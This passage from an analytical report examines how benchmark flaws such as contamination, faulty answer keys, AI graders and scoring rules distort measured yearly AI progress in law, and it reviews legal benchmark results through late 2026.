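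Savings on one task can also make little difference to a whole job. If the memo belongs to a case that takes 20 hours, saving 2.5 hours reduces the total by only 12.5%. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Measured savings can also grow without any improvement in the model, for example if lawyers get better at giving it instructions or its price falls. The easiest way to save more time is to check the drafts less carefully, but a firm that does so may not discover a missed clause until a client sues over it several years later.

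## How the tests themselves can bend a trend

A firm or hospital that has settled on a unit can still misread a series of scores, because scores can rise, level off or jump while the models' ability stays the same. An error that is the same every year does little harm. If a flaw in a test adds 3 points to every model's score, the yearly gain in points is still correct. An error distorts the trend when it changes from year to year, as many errors in legal and medical tests do.

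### Questions the models have already seen

Many benchmarks are on public websites, and developers train models on text from the web. A model may therefore have seen a test's questions, sometimes with the answers, before anyone tests it. This contamination can raise its score without making it better at new cases. Contamination can also get worse over time, as more copies of an old test appear in newer training data.

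The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for such searches, reports that 27.7% of MMLU's entries appear in one large public collection of training text. But most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on three sets of medical exam questions, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model received only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. A model that had never seen the question would have little to go on. The two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions and the weakest on 9%. Every model also scored higher on the questions it could reconstruct,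 by 7.4 points on average.

If a model gains 7.4 points on 27% of the questions, its overall score rises by 2 points. The true effect could be smaller, because easy questions may be easier to both answer and reconstruct. It could be larger, because a model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it. Two points is small compared with the 34.5-point rise in the best MedQA score between 2022 and 2026, but it is more than the gap between the four best models in the study.

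Researchers can also compare a model's results on cases published before and after its training data ends. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on the later medical cases than on the full set, by up to 3.99%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but so may outdated knowledge, since training data can't include guidelines published later. The absence of a drop is also weak evidence that a test is free of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that on coding and general-knowledge questions, the drop disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions, although the solutions stayed the same.

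The best way to guard against contamination is to keep some questions private. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 public legal and financial tasks and a separate private set. If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on equally hard private ones, contamination is a likely cause. Writing new questions every year also works, but then a higher score may only mean that the new questions were easier.

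### Wrong answers in the answer key

Faulty questions usually hold scores down, and they matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a check of MedQA in which at least three US physicians answered each question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. By unanimous vote, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure or a lab result, another 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one right answer. Physicians reviewing MedQA for *Medmarks* (2026) found a question about an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) that the test doesn't include. Other medical tests have similar faults. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) cites a MedExQA question whose official answer names the wrong nerve for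 chewing.

A perfect doctor who was marked wrong on all of these questions would score 92.6% on MedQA, a false ceiling much like the one on MMLU. But the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 94.7%, so a model can still be marked right on some of the faulty questions.

The results of Med-Gemini, a medical model from Google, suggest why. It scored 91.1% on the whole test and 91.8% once the researchers removed the questions with missing information or wrong answers, which implies that it matched the official answer on about four in five of the removed questions. A model can sometimes guess what a missing picture showed. It may also match a wrong official answer because it makes the same mistake as the examiner or has memorised the answer key.

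The highest achievable score is therefore uncertain, and so, as with MMLU, is any rate based on the errors a model could still avoid.

Other tests may have many more errors. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI auditors flagged 26.6% of the 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors, though some of those flags may be wrong.

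Rubrics also contain mistakes. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by doctors. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of those conversations for Japan, and more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice.

An answer can also be right in one country and wrong in another. One HealthBench rubric for a patient with chest pain required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 AI answers written for a Japanese patient met that criterion when the rubric was only translated, but 48 met it once the rubric gave the Japanese number. Law has the same problem because deadlines differ between states and legislatures change them. A newer model that knows the current deadline would lose marks on an old test, so progress would look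 slower than it was.

Testers can fix a flawed answer key by having several professionals correct it and then rescoring every model. Rescoring only the new models would create an artificial jump. Removing every MedQA question that a majority of physicians had doubts about raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 92.9% with no change in its answers. To save the professionals' time, testers can start with the questions on which most models give the same "wrong" answer, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did.

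### AI models as graders

Paying lawyers or doctors to mark thousands of open-ended answers would be very expensive, so most rubric-based tests use an AI model to grade them. On HealthBench, the grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks that criterion as met or not met. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

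Suppose a reply about chest pain can earn 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for warning against driving and 4 for asking what medicines the patient takes, and can lose 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that calls for an ambulance, warns against driving and recommends the dangerous dose gets 8 of the 20 possible points, or 40%.

AI graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the results page for PRBench, reports that its grader, o4-mini, agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. Macro F1 gives equal weight to agreement on met and unmet criteria, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On that measure, the experts scored slightly higher, with 0.813 to the grader's 0.801.

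In medicine, Hisada and colleagues found that nine AI graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a similar measure, while two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The comparison favors the graders because they were scored against a reference in which a panel had already settled the physicians' disagreements. Such disagreements also limit how well any grader can do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of about 22.5% between physicians.

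An AI grader can agree with experts fairly often and still be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether models recognised that information was missing. On a sample of 50 answers, four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84%, while one independent clinician accepted 70% and a stricter one accepted 52%. The AI graders also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. If newer models write in a style that AI graders mark more leniently, scores will rise even when the answers are no better.

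Replacing the grader can cause a larger distortion. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three AI graders each mark the same set of answers from 20 models to 610 conversations about mental health. The graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the most lenient one gave scores about 12 points higher on average than the strictest. Switching between those two graders could therefore raise or lower a benchmark's scores by more than a year's progress at the rate Mertens and colleagues found, even if the answers stayed the same.

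Subtracting a fixed number of points may not correct for a change of grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a second grader to re-mark saved HealthBench answers. One model's score fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, while another's fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. But *Health-SCORE* (2026), which compared three ways of running GPT-5 on HealthBench, reached the same overall conclusions when o3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader.

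A newer grader's scoring is also hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared the old and new versions of three graders on research proposals. One new version was more lenient, one seemed slightly stricter, and the third gave 93% of the proposals the same score. They recommend that before switching, testers have both versions mark a fixed set of answers, which takes about 200 calls to the models. Testers who save every answer can also have the new grader mark the whole series again.

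Even an unchanged grader is not perfectly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues had their grader mark the same answers twice against the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Random changes like these mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, so they affect the score on a single patient's case much more than a yearly trend.

### Search, computation and other changed conditions

The same model can score differently depending on how it is prompted and whether it can search the web. Med-Gemini answers a MedQA question several times and, if its answers conflict, searches the web and tries again. With more rounds of searching, which also use more computation, its score rose from 87.2% to 91.1%. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA in 2023, and 90.2% with MedPrompt, a set of specialised prompting techniques. A plot of those two scores by date would show a gain of about four points, even though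 both came from GPT-4.

Search can raise or lower a model's score. On PRBench's hardest legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 35.2% to 39.8% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.7% to 25.5%. Akyürek and colleagues think the models whose scores fell relied too much on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

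The format of the questions can matter even more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked for written answers, the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A benchmark that made the same switch could show a large drop even if the models had not changed. The options also narrowed the gap between models. The larger model from each company beat the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much models improve from year to year.

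Better tools help a hospital that buys the whole system, but they don't show that the model itself has improved. Testers can separate the two effects by publishing one series of results with the tools, prompts and amount of computation held fixed, and another for the best system available each year, with its cost per task.

### How the scoring rule can create a wall and a leap

The same verdicts can produce different trends, depending on whether testers report the share of criteria met or the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion. The table shows the second measure, the all-pass score, for a task with 20 criteria.

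| Chance of meeting each criterion | Criteria independent | Five groups of four that pass or fail together | All 20 pass or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 33% | 80% |
| 85% | 4% | 44% | 85% |
| 90% | 12% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 77% | 95% |
| 98% | 67% | 90% | 98% |

Suppose each answer is graded on 20 independent criteria, and the all-pass score is the share of answers that meet all of them. If a model improves from 80% to 90% on each criterion, its all-pass score rises by only 11 points, and observers might conclude that progress had stalled. A further improvement from 90% to 98% raises the score by 55 points, which looks like a breakthrough. The rubric score, which averages the criteria with equal weights, rises by 10 points and then by 8.

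The pattern changes if failures cluster, as they often do in practice. If the 20 criteria fall into five groups, and the criteria within each group pass or fail together, the all-pass score starts much higher and rises more evenly. If all 20 pass or fail together, the all-pass score equals the rubric score, and the flat stretch near zero and the sudden jump both disappear.

Medical tests use both all-or-nothing and rubric scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic health records and counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. It also includes HealthBench Professional, which uses a rubric score adjusted for the length of the answer. Without that adjustment, scores could rise simply because newer models write more, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

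Neither rule is right for every purpose. PRBench's legal tasks have a median of 17 criteria, some of which PRBench describes as "nice-to-have", so a sound memo that lacked an optional detail would fail under all-pass scoring. A law firm might find it more useful to know the share of answers that meet every essential criterion. If testers publish the result for each criterion, readers can calculate all of these scores and see how much the failures cluster.

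### Tests built from what models fail

Benchmark makers often choose tasks that current models get wrong. PRBench ranked its tasks by the models' average scores and put the 250 hardest legal ones in a separate set. The best score was 50% on all the legal tasks and 37% on the hard ones. Someone who compared the first figure with the second would think the models had become worse, though they had not changed.

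On the hard set itself, the bias usually makes progress look too fast instead. Suppose a model always fails 200 tasks and has an even chance on another 100. In one run it fails about 250, and the test's makers keep those as their hard set, so the model's score on that set is zero. If the same model ran again, it would pass about 25 of the 250, because about 50 of its failures were bad luck. A new model of the same ability would therefore seem to have gained about 10 percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian found that most repeated attempts at software tasks have the same result, which suggests that luck plays a smaller part there, but luck would still exaggerate the first gain. Running the old model again on the chosen tasks, and measuring gains from that score, solves the problem.

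Choosing hard questions also tends to pick out faulty ones. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes 319 MedQA questions. A version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly, according to the answer key, but only one of the clinicians who reviewed them agreed with the key more than 57.1% of the time. Some questions were probably just difficult, and some clinicians had trained in Britain, where practice differs from the American practice the exam assumes. But if many of the official answers are wrong, later models' scores will level off much sooner on the hard set than on the full test, even if the models keep improving.

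Developers stop reporting scores on saturated tests, as they did with MMLU, so the tests still in use are mostly ones on which scores have room to rise quickly. Averaging the yearly gains on these tests tends to overstate the long-run rate in points, while including saturated tests would understate it. On the four exam sets in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models got the same 47% of the questions right and none got another 3.5% right, so only about half of the questions could show any difference between the models.

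A better method is to choose tasks from professionals' ordinary work, including easy and very hard ones, without looking at which ones models fail. Such a test stays useful for longer. When it saturates, its makers can link it statistically to a harder test if enough models have been scored on both.

### What a sound yearly series would need

To support a yearly rate for law or medicine, testers would have to give every year's models the same private tasks under the same conditions. Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Flathers and colleagues estimated the scores of two versions of the model Kimi with a margin of error of about 2 points each. The margin on the difference was 1.8 points because both versions answered the same conversations. It would have been about 3 points with separate sets. Private tasks can still leak, since testers usually have to send them to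 the AI companies' servers, so it would be sensible to hold some back for a later check.

The grader should be a model that the testers can store and run themselves, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. Partly for this reason, Hisada and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. It also agreed with the physicians' reference more closely than the larger commercial models did. Testers should decide in advance how good a grader has to be. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians separately mark 159 answers. It would accept the AI grader if its agreement with the majority was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own agreement, or was statistically compatible with their average.

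Published margins of error need to account for the choice of tasks. Scale AI reports GPT-5's score on PRBench's finance tasks as 51.32, plus or minus 0.17. A margin that small can only reflect how much the score varies when the same tasks are run again, and a different sample of tasks would change the score much more. With 500 pass-or-fail tasks and scores near 60%, the margin on a yearly gain could be as large as 6 points, so a measured gain of 10 points would be consistent with a true gain of anywhere from 4 to 16.

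Professionals should also do the same tasks, with the same time and tools, and have the same grader mark their work. A rise from 40% to 50% on a legal test brings a model close to experienced lawyers if they score 55%, but leaves it far behind if they score 95%. The lawyers' saved answers also help check the test itself. If their average rises by 5 points when a new grader marks the same memos, the change of grader caused that rise and probably some of the models' apparent progress that year.

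## The record in law

The longest series of legal scores comes from one benchmark made up of short questions. Most tests of realistic legal work date from late 2025 or 2026, and their makers often change the tasks or the grading within months of the first results. Any estimate of yearly improvement in law therefore depends heavily on that benchmark, which covers only a small part of what lawyers do.

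### The bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI said this put GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5, which scored 213, was around the bottom 10%.

Eric Martínez re-analysed GPT-4's bar exam result in 2024 and concluded that the reported percentile was too high. It appeared to be based on a February sitting of the exam, which attracts many people who failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers. Among people who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He also questioned how the essays were graded.

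GPT-4's score of 298 can rank near the top or slightly below the middle, depending on the comparison group. Percentiles are also a poor measure of the rate of progress. Many test takers score near the middle, so a modest gain there can move a model past a large share of them.

### LegalBench

The *LegalBench* page from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gives a longer record. The company has run 151 models on LegalBench, a large public collection of legal tasks such as recalling a rule, deciding whether a fact matters to a legal issue, predicting an outcome or interpreting a clause. The answers are short, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

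GPT-3.5 scored 64.4%, and Claude Fable 5 led in October 2026 with 88.6%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) dates the start of this rise to early 2023, so the best score rose about 24 points in roughly 3.7 years, or 6.5 points a year. The error rate fell by about 26% a year.

Most of the gain came early. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, scored 80.5%, two thirds of the way from GPT-3.5's score to Claude Fable 5's. Starting from GPT-3.5 also makes the early rise look steeper than it was, because the list omits the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and would probably have scored well above GPT-3.5.

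The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 87.0%, a gain of 4.8 points that cut the error rate by 27%. In the following eleven months, the best score rose by only 1.5 points.

This could be a real slowdown on short legal questions, or scores could be nearing the highest the test realistically allows. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe "notice requirements". The answer key gives Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but two of the models that Vals AI discusses lost the point by citing Rule 5, which covers later documents. Vals AI calls the question tricky because it only implies which notice is meant. If many questions are ambiguous in this way, even an excellent lawyer would score below 100%.

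Newer models also don't always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 82.8% on LegalBench, below GPT-5's 86.0%, although it did far better than GPT-5 on the professional assignments in GDPval. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.6% on LegalBench, below Opus 4.7's 85.3%. A law firm that uses one company's models could therefore see their LegalBench score fall in a year when the highest score by any model rises.

### Research questions where every element counts

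Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* comes closer to what a junior lawyer does. An agent gets a question about US law and up to three hours to search cases and the web, then writes an answer with sources. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and the rubrics, which average about nine elements each. An AI grader checks the answer for each element, and the answer passes only if it contains all of them.

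One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer and leased them through a finance company. The cooling systems failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulage company stopped paying rent. To answer correctly, an agent has to recognise that this is a "finance lease", under which the company generally has to keep paying even though the trailers don't work. An agent that missed this could confidently give advice that put the company in default.

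According to Zhang and colleagues, the best score was 48% in July 2026 and 55% in October. By 5 November it was 55.8%. The scores rise in steps of 0.48 points, which implies the test has 208 questions, so the top five models are only two questions apart.

The test dates are misleading about when the models improved. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scores 55.3% on the November leaderboard, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads it by one question. The best models' performance had therefore risen steeply by the time Opus 5 came out and has barely changed in the more than three months since.

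Two Google models show how much the choice of test matters. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, from September, the scores changed as follows:

- On LegalBench, the score rose from 87.4% to 88.3%, and the error rate fell by 7 percent.
- On Legal Research Bench, the score rose from 20.7% to 54.8%, and the error rate fell by 43 percent.

Both comparisons are accurate, but LegalBench scores had little room left to improve. Scores on Legal Research Bench also depend on skills such as searching persistently and checking sources, which are useful well beyond law.

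Some of the second gain came from extra work on each question. Argon took 31 minutes and cost $6.45 per question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 4 minutes and cost $1.10. Less work per question may explain a drop at OpenAI, from 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at $21.61 per question to 28.9% for GPT-6 Sol at $4.90. A client who needs one reliable answer would happily pay a few dollars more, but part of the gain may not come from better legal reasoning.

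The agents had the most trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or overlapping laws. They averaged 20.7% on those questions, compared with 28.4% overall. Scores also varied by field, from 15.9% in family law to 48.8% in health law. The family-law figure is based on only 22 questions, but it still gives family lawyers reason to be wary of relying on the overall score.

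### Whole assignments

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. The benchmark tests agents on producing the documents a lawyer would hand to a client or a partner. In one public task, the agent has to read the contracts of a company about to be bought, find the clauses the purchase would trigger, and write a report for the deal team.

Blockchain.News (2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 criteria per task. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion for that task. In Harvey's first results, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%.

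By October, the best score had risen from 7% to about 25%. The first results came from Harvey itself and the later ones from Vals AI, which uses 120 private tasks, so some of the rise may come from the change in tasks or testing conditions. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* page, the private tasks included 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy, which Harvey later removed. Up to 17 of the 120 tasks had therefore been impossible to pass. Vals AI started a new series after the repairs and some changes to its own software, and warns against comparing its scores with those in the old one. In November, Gemini 4 Argon led the new series with 27.1%.

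Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. With about 60 criteria per task, even a low failure rate leaves at least one mistake in most tasks. A partner who doesn't know where the mistake is has to check the whole document.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* compares models released only two months apart, but the comparison is cleaner because both were given the same version of the test. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, passed 8.6% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, passed 15.0%. Vals AI found a similar rise, from 7.1% to 16.3%. On Artificial Analysis' version, the share of criteria missed fell by about a third, from 9.4% to 6.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain with only 120 tasks, but results from two separate tests indicate that the newer model is considerably better.

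Other tests give a starting level but no usable rate:

- PRBench's hard legal tasks come from professionals' own client work. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Reasoning Bench*, report a best rubric score of 0.37. Scale AI lists GPT-5 at 0.36 and the older o3 at 0.35, so the gap between those two generations was tiny.
- APEX-Agents, from Mercor, combines corporate law with investment banking and management consulting. The best agent passed 24% of the tasks at its launch in January 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but Mercor has since revised the tasks, and the headline score doesn't separate law from the other two professions.
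- GDPx, which SemiAnalysis launched on 2 November 2026, covers eleven fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law, and that the best overall score was 12%.

According to Under30CEO, each GDPx task has a default limit of eight hours, and in a finance example the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. A zero on such a task could mean either that the model missed one point or that it misunderstood the whole case.

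A law firm can learn little about a model's level from a single score. In November 2026, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 50.5% on Legal Research Bench, 9.2% on Vals AI's version of Harvey's benchmark, and zero on the legal part of GDPx.

Many of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Scale AI and Mercor sell expert-made training data to AI developers, and so do the 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks for GDPx. A hard test helps advertise their data by suggesting that models need more of it. Harvey may benefit from a test on which general-purpose models struggle and specialised legal tools can do better. A commercial interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to trust a result more when someone else has repeated it, as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have done with Harvey's test.

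### The yearly rates

The table converts the best available series for successive models into yearly rates. The "error rate" in the last two rows is the share of tasks on which the work missed at least one criterion.

| Test and period | First score | Last score | Points per year | Yearly fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, early 2023 to October 2026 | 64.4% | 88.6% | 6.5 | 26% |
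| LegalBench, November 2024 to November 2025 | 82.2% | 87.0% | 4.8 | 27% |
| LegalBench, November 2025 to October 2026 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 1.7 | 13% |
| Legal Research Bench, July to November 2026 | 48% | 55.8% | 23 | 38% |
| Harvey's benchmark, May to October 2026 | 7% | 25% | 43 | 40% |

The last two rows extrapolate four or five months of results to a full year, so they roughly describe a short period and are not forecasts. One strong release can account for most of the improvement in such a period, as Opus 5 did on Legal Research Bench.

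One series, LegalBench, supports "10 percent a year", but only if the figure means relative growth in the score rather than percentage points. Its best score grew by 9 percent a year from early 2023 to October 2026, or by about 10 percent a year if the period ends in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Growth has been very uneven around that average. Since GPT-4 Turbo, the score has grown by only about 3 percent a year, and in the last eleven months by less than 2 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year cannot continue, because it would take a score of 88.6% past 100% in the second year.

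No series in the table gained close to ten percentage points a year. LegalBench gained fewer, and the two tests of longer work gained far more. LegalBench's error rate fell 13 percent over the last year, which is fairly close to 10 percent, but the fall was twice as large the year before.

The odds of a correct answer on LegalBench grew by 48 percent a year over the whole period, and by 45 percent between November 2024 and November 2025. Both rates are very close to the 45 percent that Mertens and colleagues found for written work in general, so short legal questions seem to have followed the general trend for much of the record. Growth fell to about 17 percent a year after November 2025, which is either a break from that trend or a result of the limits of an old test.

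### Benchmarks and the market for legal work

In a November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues examine whether better AI has changed who does legal work. They model three choices: whether a person hires a lawyer, whether a company does its legal work in-house, and which outside firm gets the work that remains.

A person who represents herself saves the lawyer's fee but has a smaller chance of winning and has to write the documents. Suppose her claim is worth $10,000. A lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 70% of such cases, while she would win 40% and put in $5,000 worth of effort. Either option costs more than she can expect to win, so she drops the claim. If AI halves her effort, suing alone has an expected gain of $1,500, and she files. If the claim were worth $20,000, she would have hired the lawyer before AI, but with AI she does better alone.

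In US federal courts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It then rose from 11.4% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Anything that affected both groups, such as a change in filing fees, would cancel out. They found a relative increase of 6.6 points by 2025, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was largest where people have to draft a full complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 26% to 38%. California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form, saw no increase in filings.

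The pattern is consistent with AI making drafting cheaper, but it doesn't measure how good the drafting is. The increase followed growth in ChatGPT's weekly users from about 40 million in 2023 to 490 million in 2025, and could have happened even if the models had not improved. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

Companies have changed less. In the paper's model, a company brings a type of work in-house when it has enough of it to cover the fixed cost:

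minimum number of jobs per year = fixed cost ÷ (outside price − inside cost per job)

If an in-house contracts team costs $300,000 a year plus $1,000 per contract, and an outside firm charges $2,000 per contract, the company needs at least 300 contracts a year for the team to break even. If AI cuts the team's cost per contract to $500, the threshold falls to 200. But if the outside firm also uses AI and lowers its price to $1,500, the threshold returns to 300, and the company has no new reason to hire lawyers.

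The share of privately employed lawyers who worked outside law firms was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unreliable AI may be one reason the share barely changed, since a company that replaces outside counsel needs work it can depend on. This is hard to test because their employment data end in 2024, while most of their benchmark results for complex work come from 2026. The employment data therefore can't show whether the recent gains have started to change companies' hiring.

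The largest law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025, while a sample of them billed almost the same number of hours as the year before. The paper's model may explain this. In it, AI improves cheaper firms, so the clients who care most about price move their work there, and the expensive firms keep clients who are willing to pay more. Fees can therefore rise while costs fall, so a firm's prices and revenue are poor evidence of how capable AI has become.

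Zhang and colleagues plot benchmark results from 2023 to 2026 on two charts. The first shows tests that give partial credit, including LegalBench, at 89%, and three from micro1, a company that builds tests with legal experts. The best models scored 58% on ContractBench (contract review), 51% on LegalReasonBench (long legal matters) and 50% on RedlineBench (contract negotiation). The second shows tests on which the work has to meet every criterion. The best results there were 55% on Legal Research Bench, 25% on Harvey's benchmark and zero on LegalReasonBench.

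LegalReasonBench has 50 matters divided into 122 assignments. Its rubrics follow the order in which lawyers learn to write an analysis: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. No model met every criterion on any matter. The best model scored 51%, so it missed about half of the weighted criteria and was far from finishing the work.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models perform well on individual legal tasks but cannot yet reliably complete demanding work with many steps. All three work for micro1, and one led the development of its legal benchmarks. They disclose this and point out that independent tests lead to the same conclusion. Results from Harvey's benchmark support it, since models that meet more than 90% of the criteria still fail most of the tasks.

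This conclusion describes AI's current level, however, and gives little indication of how fast it is improving. Scores that give credit only when every criterion is met have risen much faster in 2026 than LegalBench scores. A law firm could reasonably refuse to delegate a whole matter to AI today and still expect to reconsider within a year.

The paper also gives a reason not to predict AI's effect from benchmark scores for each area of law. Patent and tax work scored relatively high on Harvey's benchmark, and lawyers' hours in both fell between 2019 and 2025, but much of that decline came before ChatGPT's release. Areas also ranked differently on ContractBench, where commercial leases scored highest, although real estate scored fairly low on Harvey's benchmark.

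### AI, lawyers and law students

Controlled trials show how much AI helps a person, which is often what a firm wants to know. In 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz randomly assigned 60 law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task.

In a later trial, published in 2025, Schwarcz and other colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. This time both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

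The two trials used different tasks and different students, so the difference between their results can't be converted into a yearly rate of improvement. They do suggest that the tools went from mainly saving time to also improving the quality of the work, which matters to a firm. But students have more to gain from the tools than a partner who has drafted hundreds of similar letters, and both trials used models that are now old.

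Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a February 2025 test in which Vals AI compared AI's work with lawyers' work on tasks that included summarising documents and marking up contracts. Law firms set the tasks, and a company called Cognia supplied the lawyers. An automated system received the answers without any indication of who had written them and compared them with reference answers.

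An October 2025 follow-up on legal research tested ChatGPT and three legal products on 200 questions about US law. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both ChatGPT and the legal products matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders in legal research were absent.

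Vals AI's two studies tested different tasks and mostly different products, so they don't form a series either. Both include lawyers' scores on the same questions, which readers need in order to judge whether a model's score is good.

The gap between models may also depend on how hard the work is. Percipient's *New Study* (2026), a press release from a company that sells legal services and technology, reports that nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of each other on document review. But the scores differed by up to 37 points on an analysis of insurance coverage. A firm that uses AI only to sort documents may therefore see little benefit from switching to a better model, even while models improve quickly at analysis.

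### Invented citations and facts

Courts can sanction lawyers who cite made-up cases, so a firm may care more about how often a tool invents cases than about its average score. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search real legal databases. The tools gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. In many of these errors, the tool cited a real case that didn't support the claim, which is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist.

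Artificial Analysis now counts material hallucinations, or important invented facts, in agents' work on Harvey's tasks. Its graders check the work against the documents the agent received. In November 2026, the rates for the models it listed ranged from 0.03 per task, or about one in every 33 tasks, to 1.68 per task. These figures can't be compared with the Stanford results, because they measure errors per task rather than the share of answers with an error, and they include invented facts of all kinds.

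Rates of invention also show no steady yearly improvement. GPT-6 Astra had 0.03 inventions per task in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.06 in November at the same setting. The differences between companies were much larger. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model listed, but also had the highest rate of invention, at 1.68 per task.

Artificial Analysis gives a model no credit for a task if its work contains even one material hallucination, and this rule can reverse a ranking. On Vals AI's version of the test, which has no such rule, Meta's Muse Wonder beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 23.8% to 16.3%. On Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-6.2 Astra won by 15.0% to 10.0%. The two versions also use different graders, but Muse Wonder averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task, which probably explains much of its lower score. A firm that chose Muse Wonder based on Vals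 AI's ranking would get work that met more of the criteria but would have to check it for many more invented facts.

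## The record in medicine

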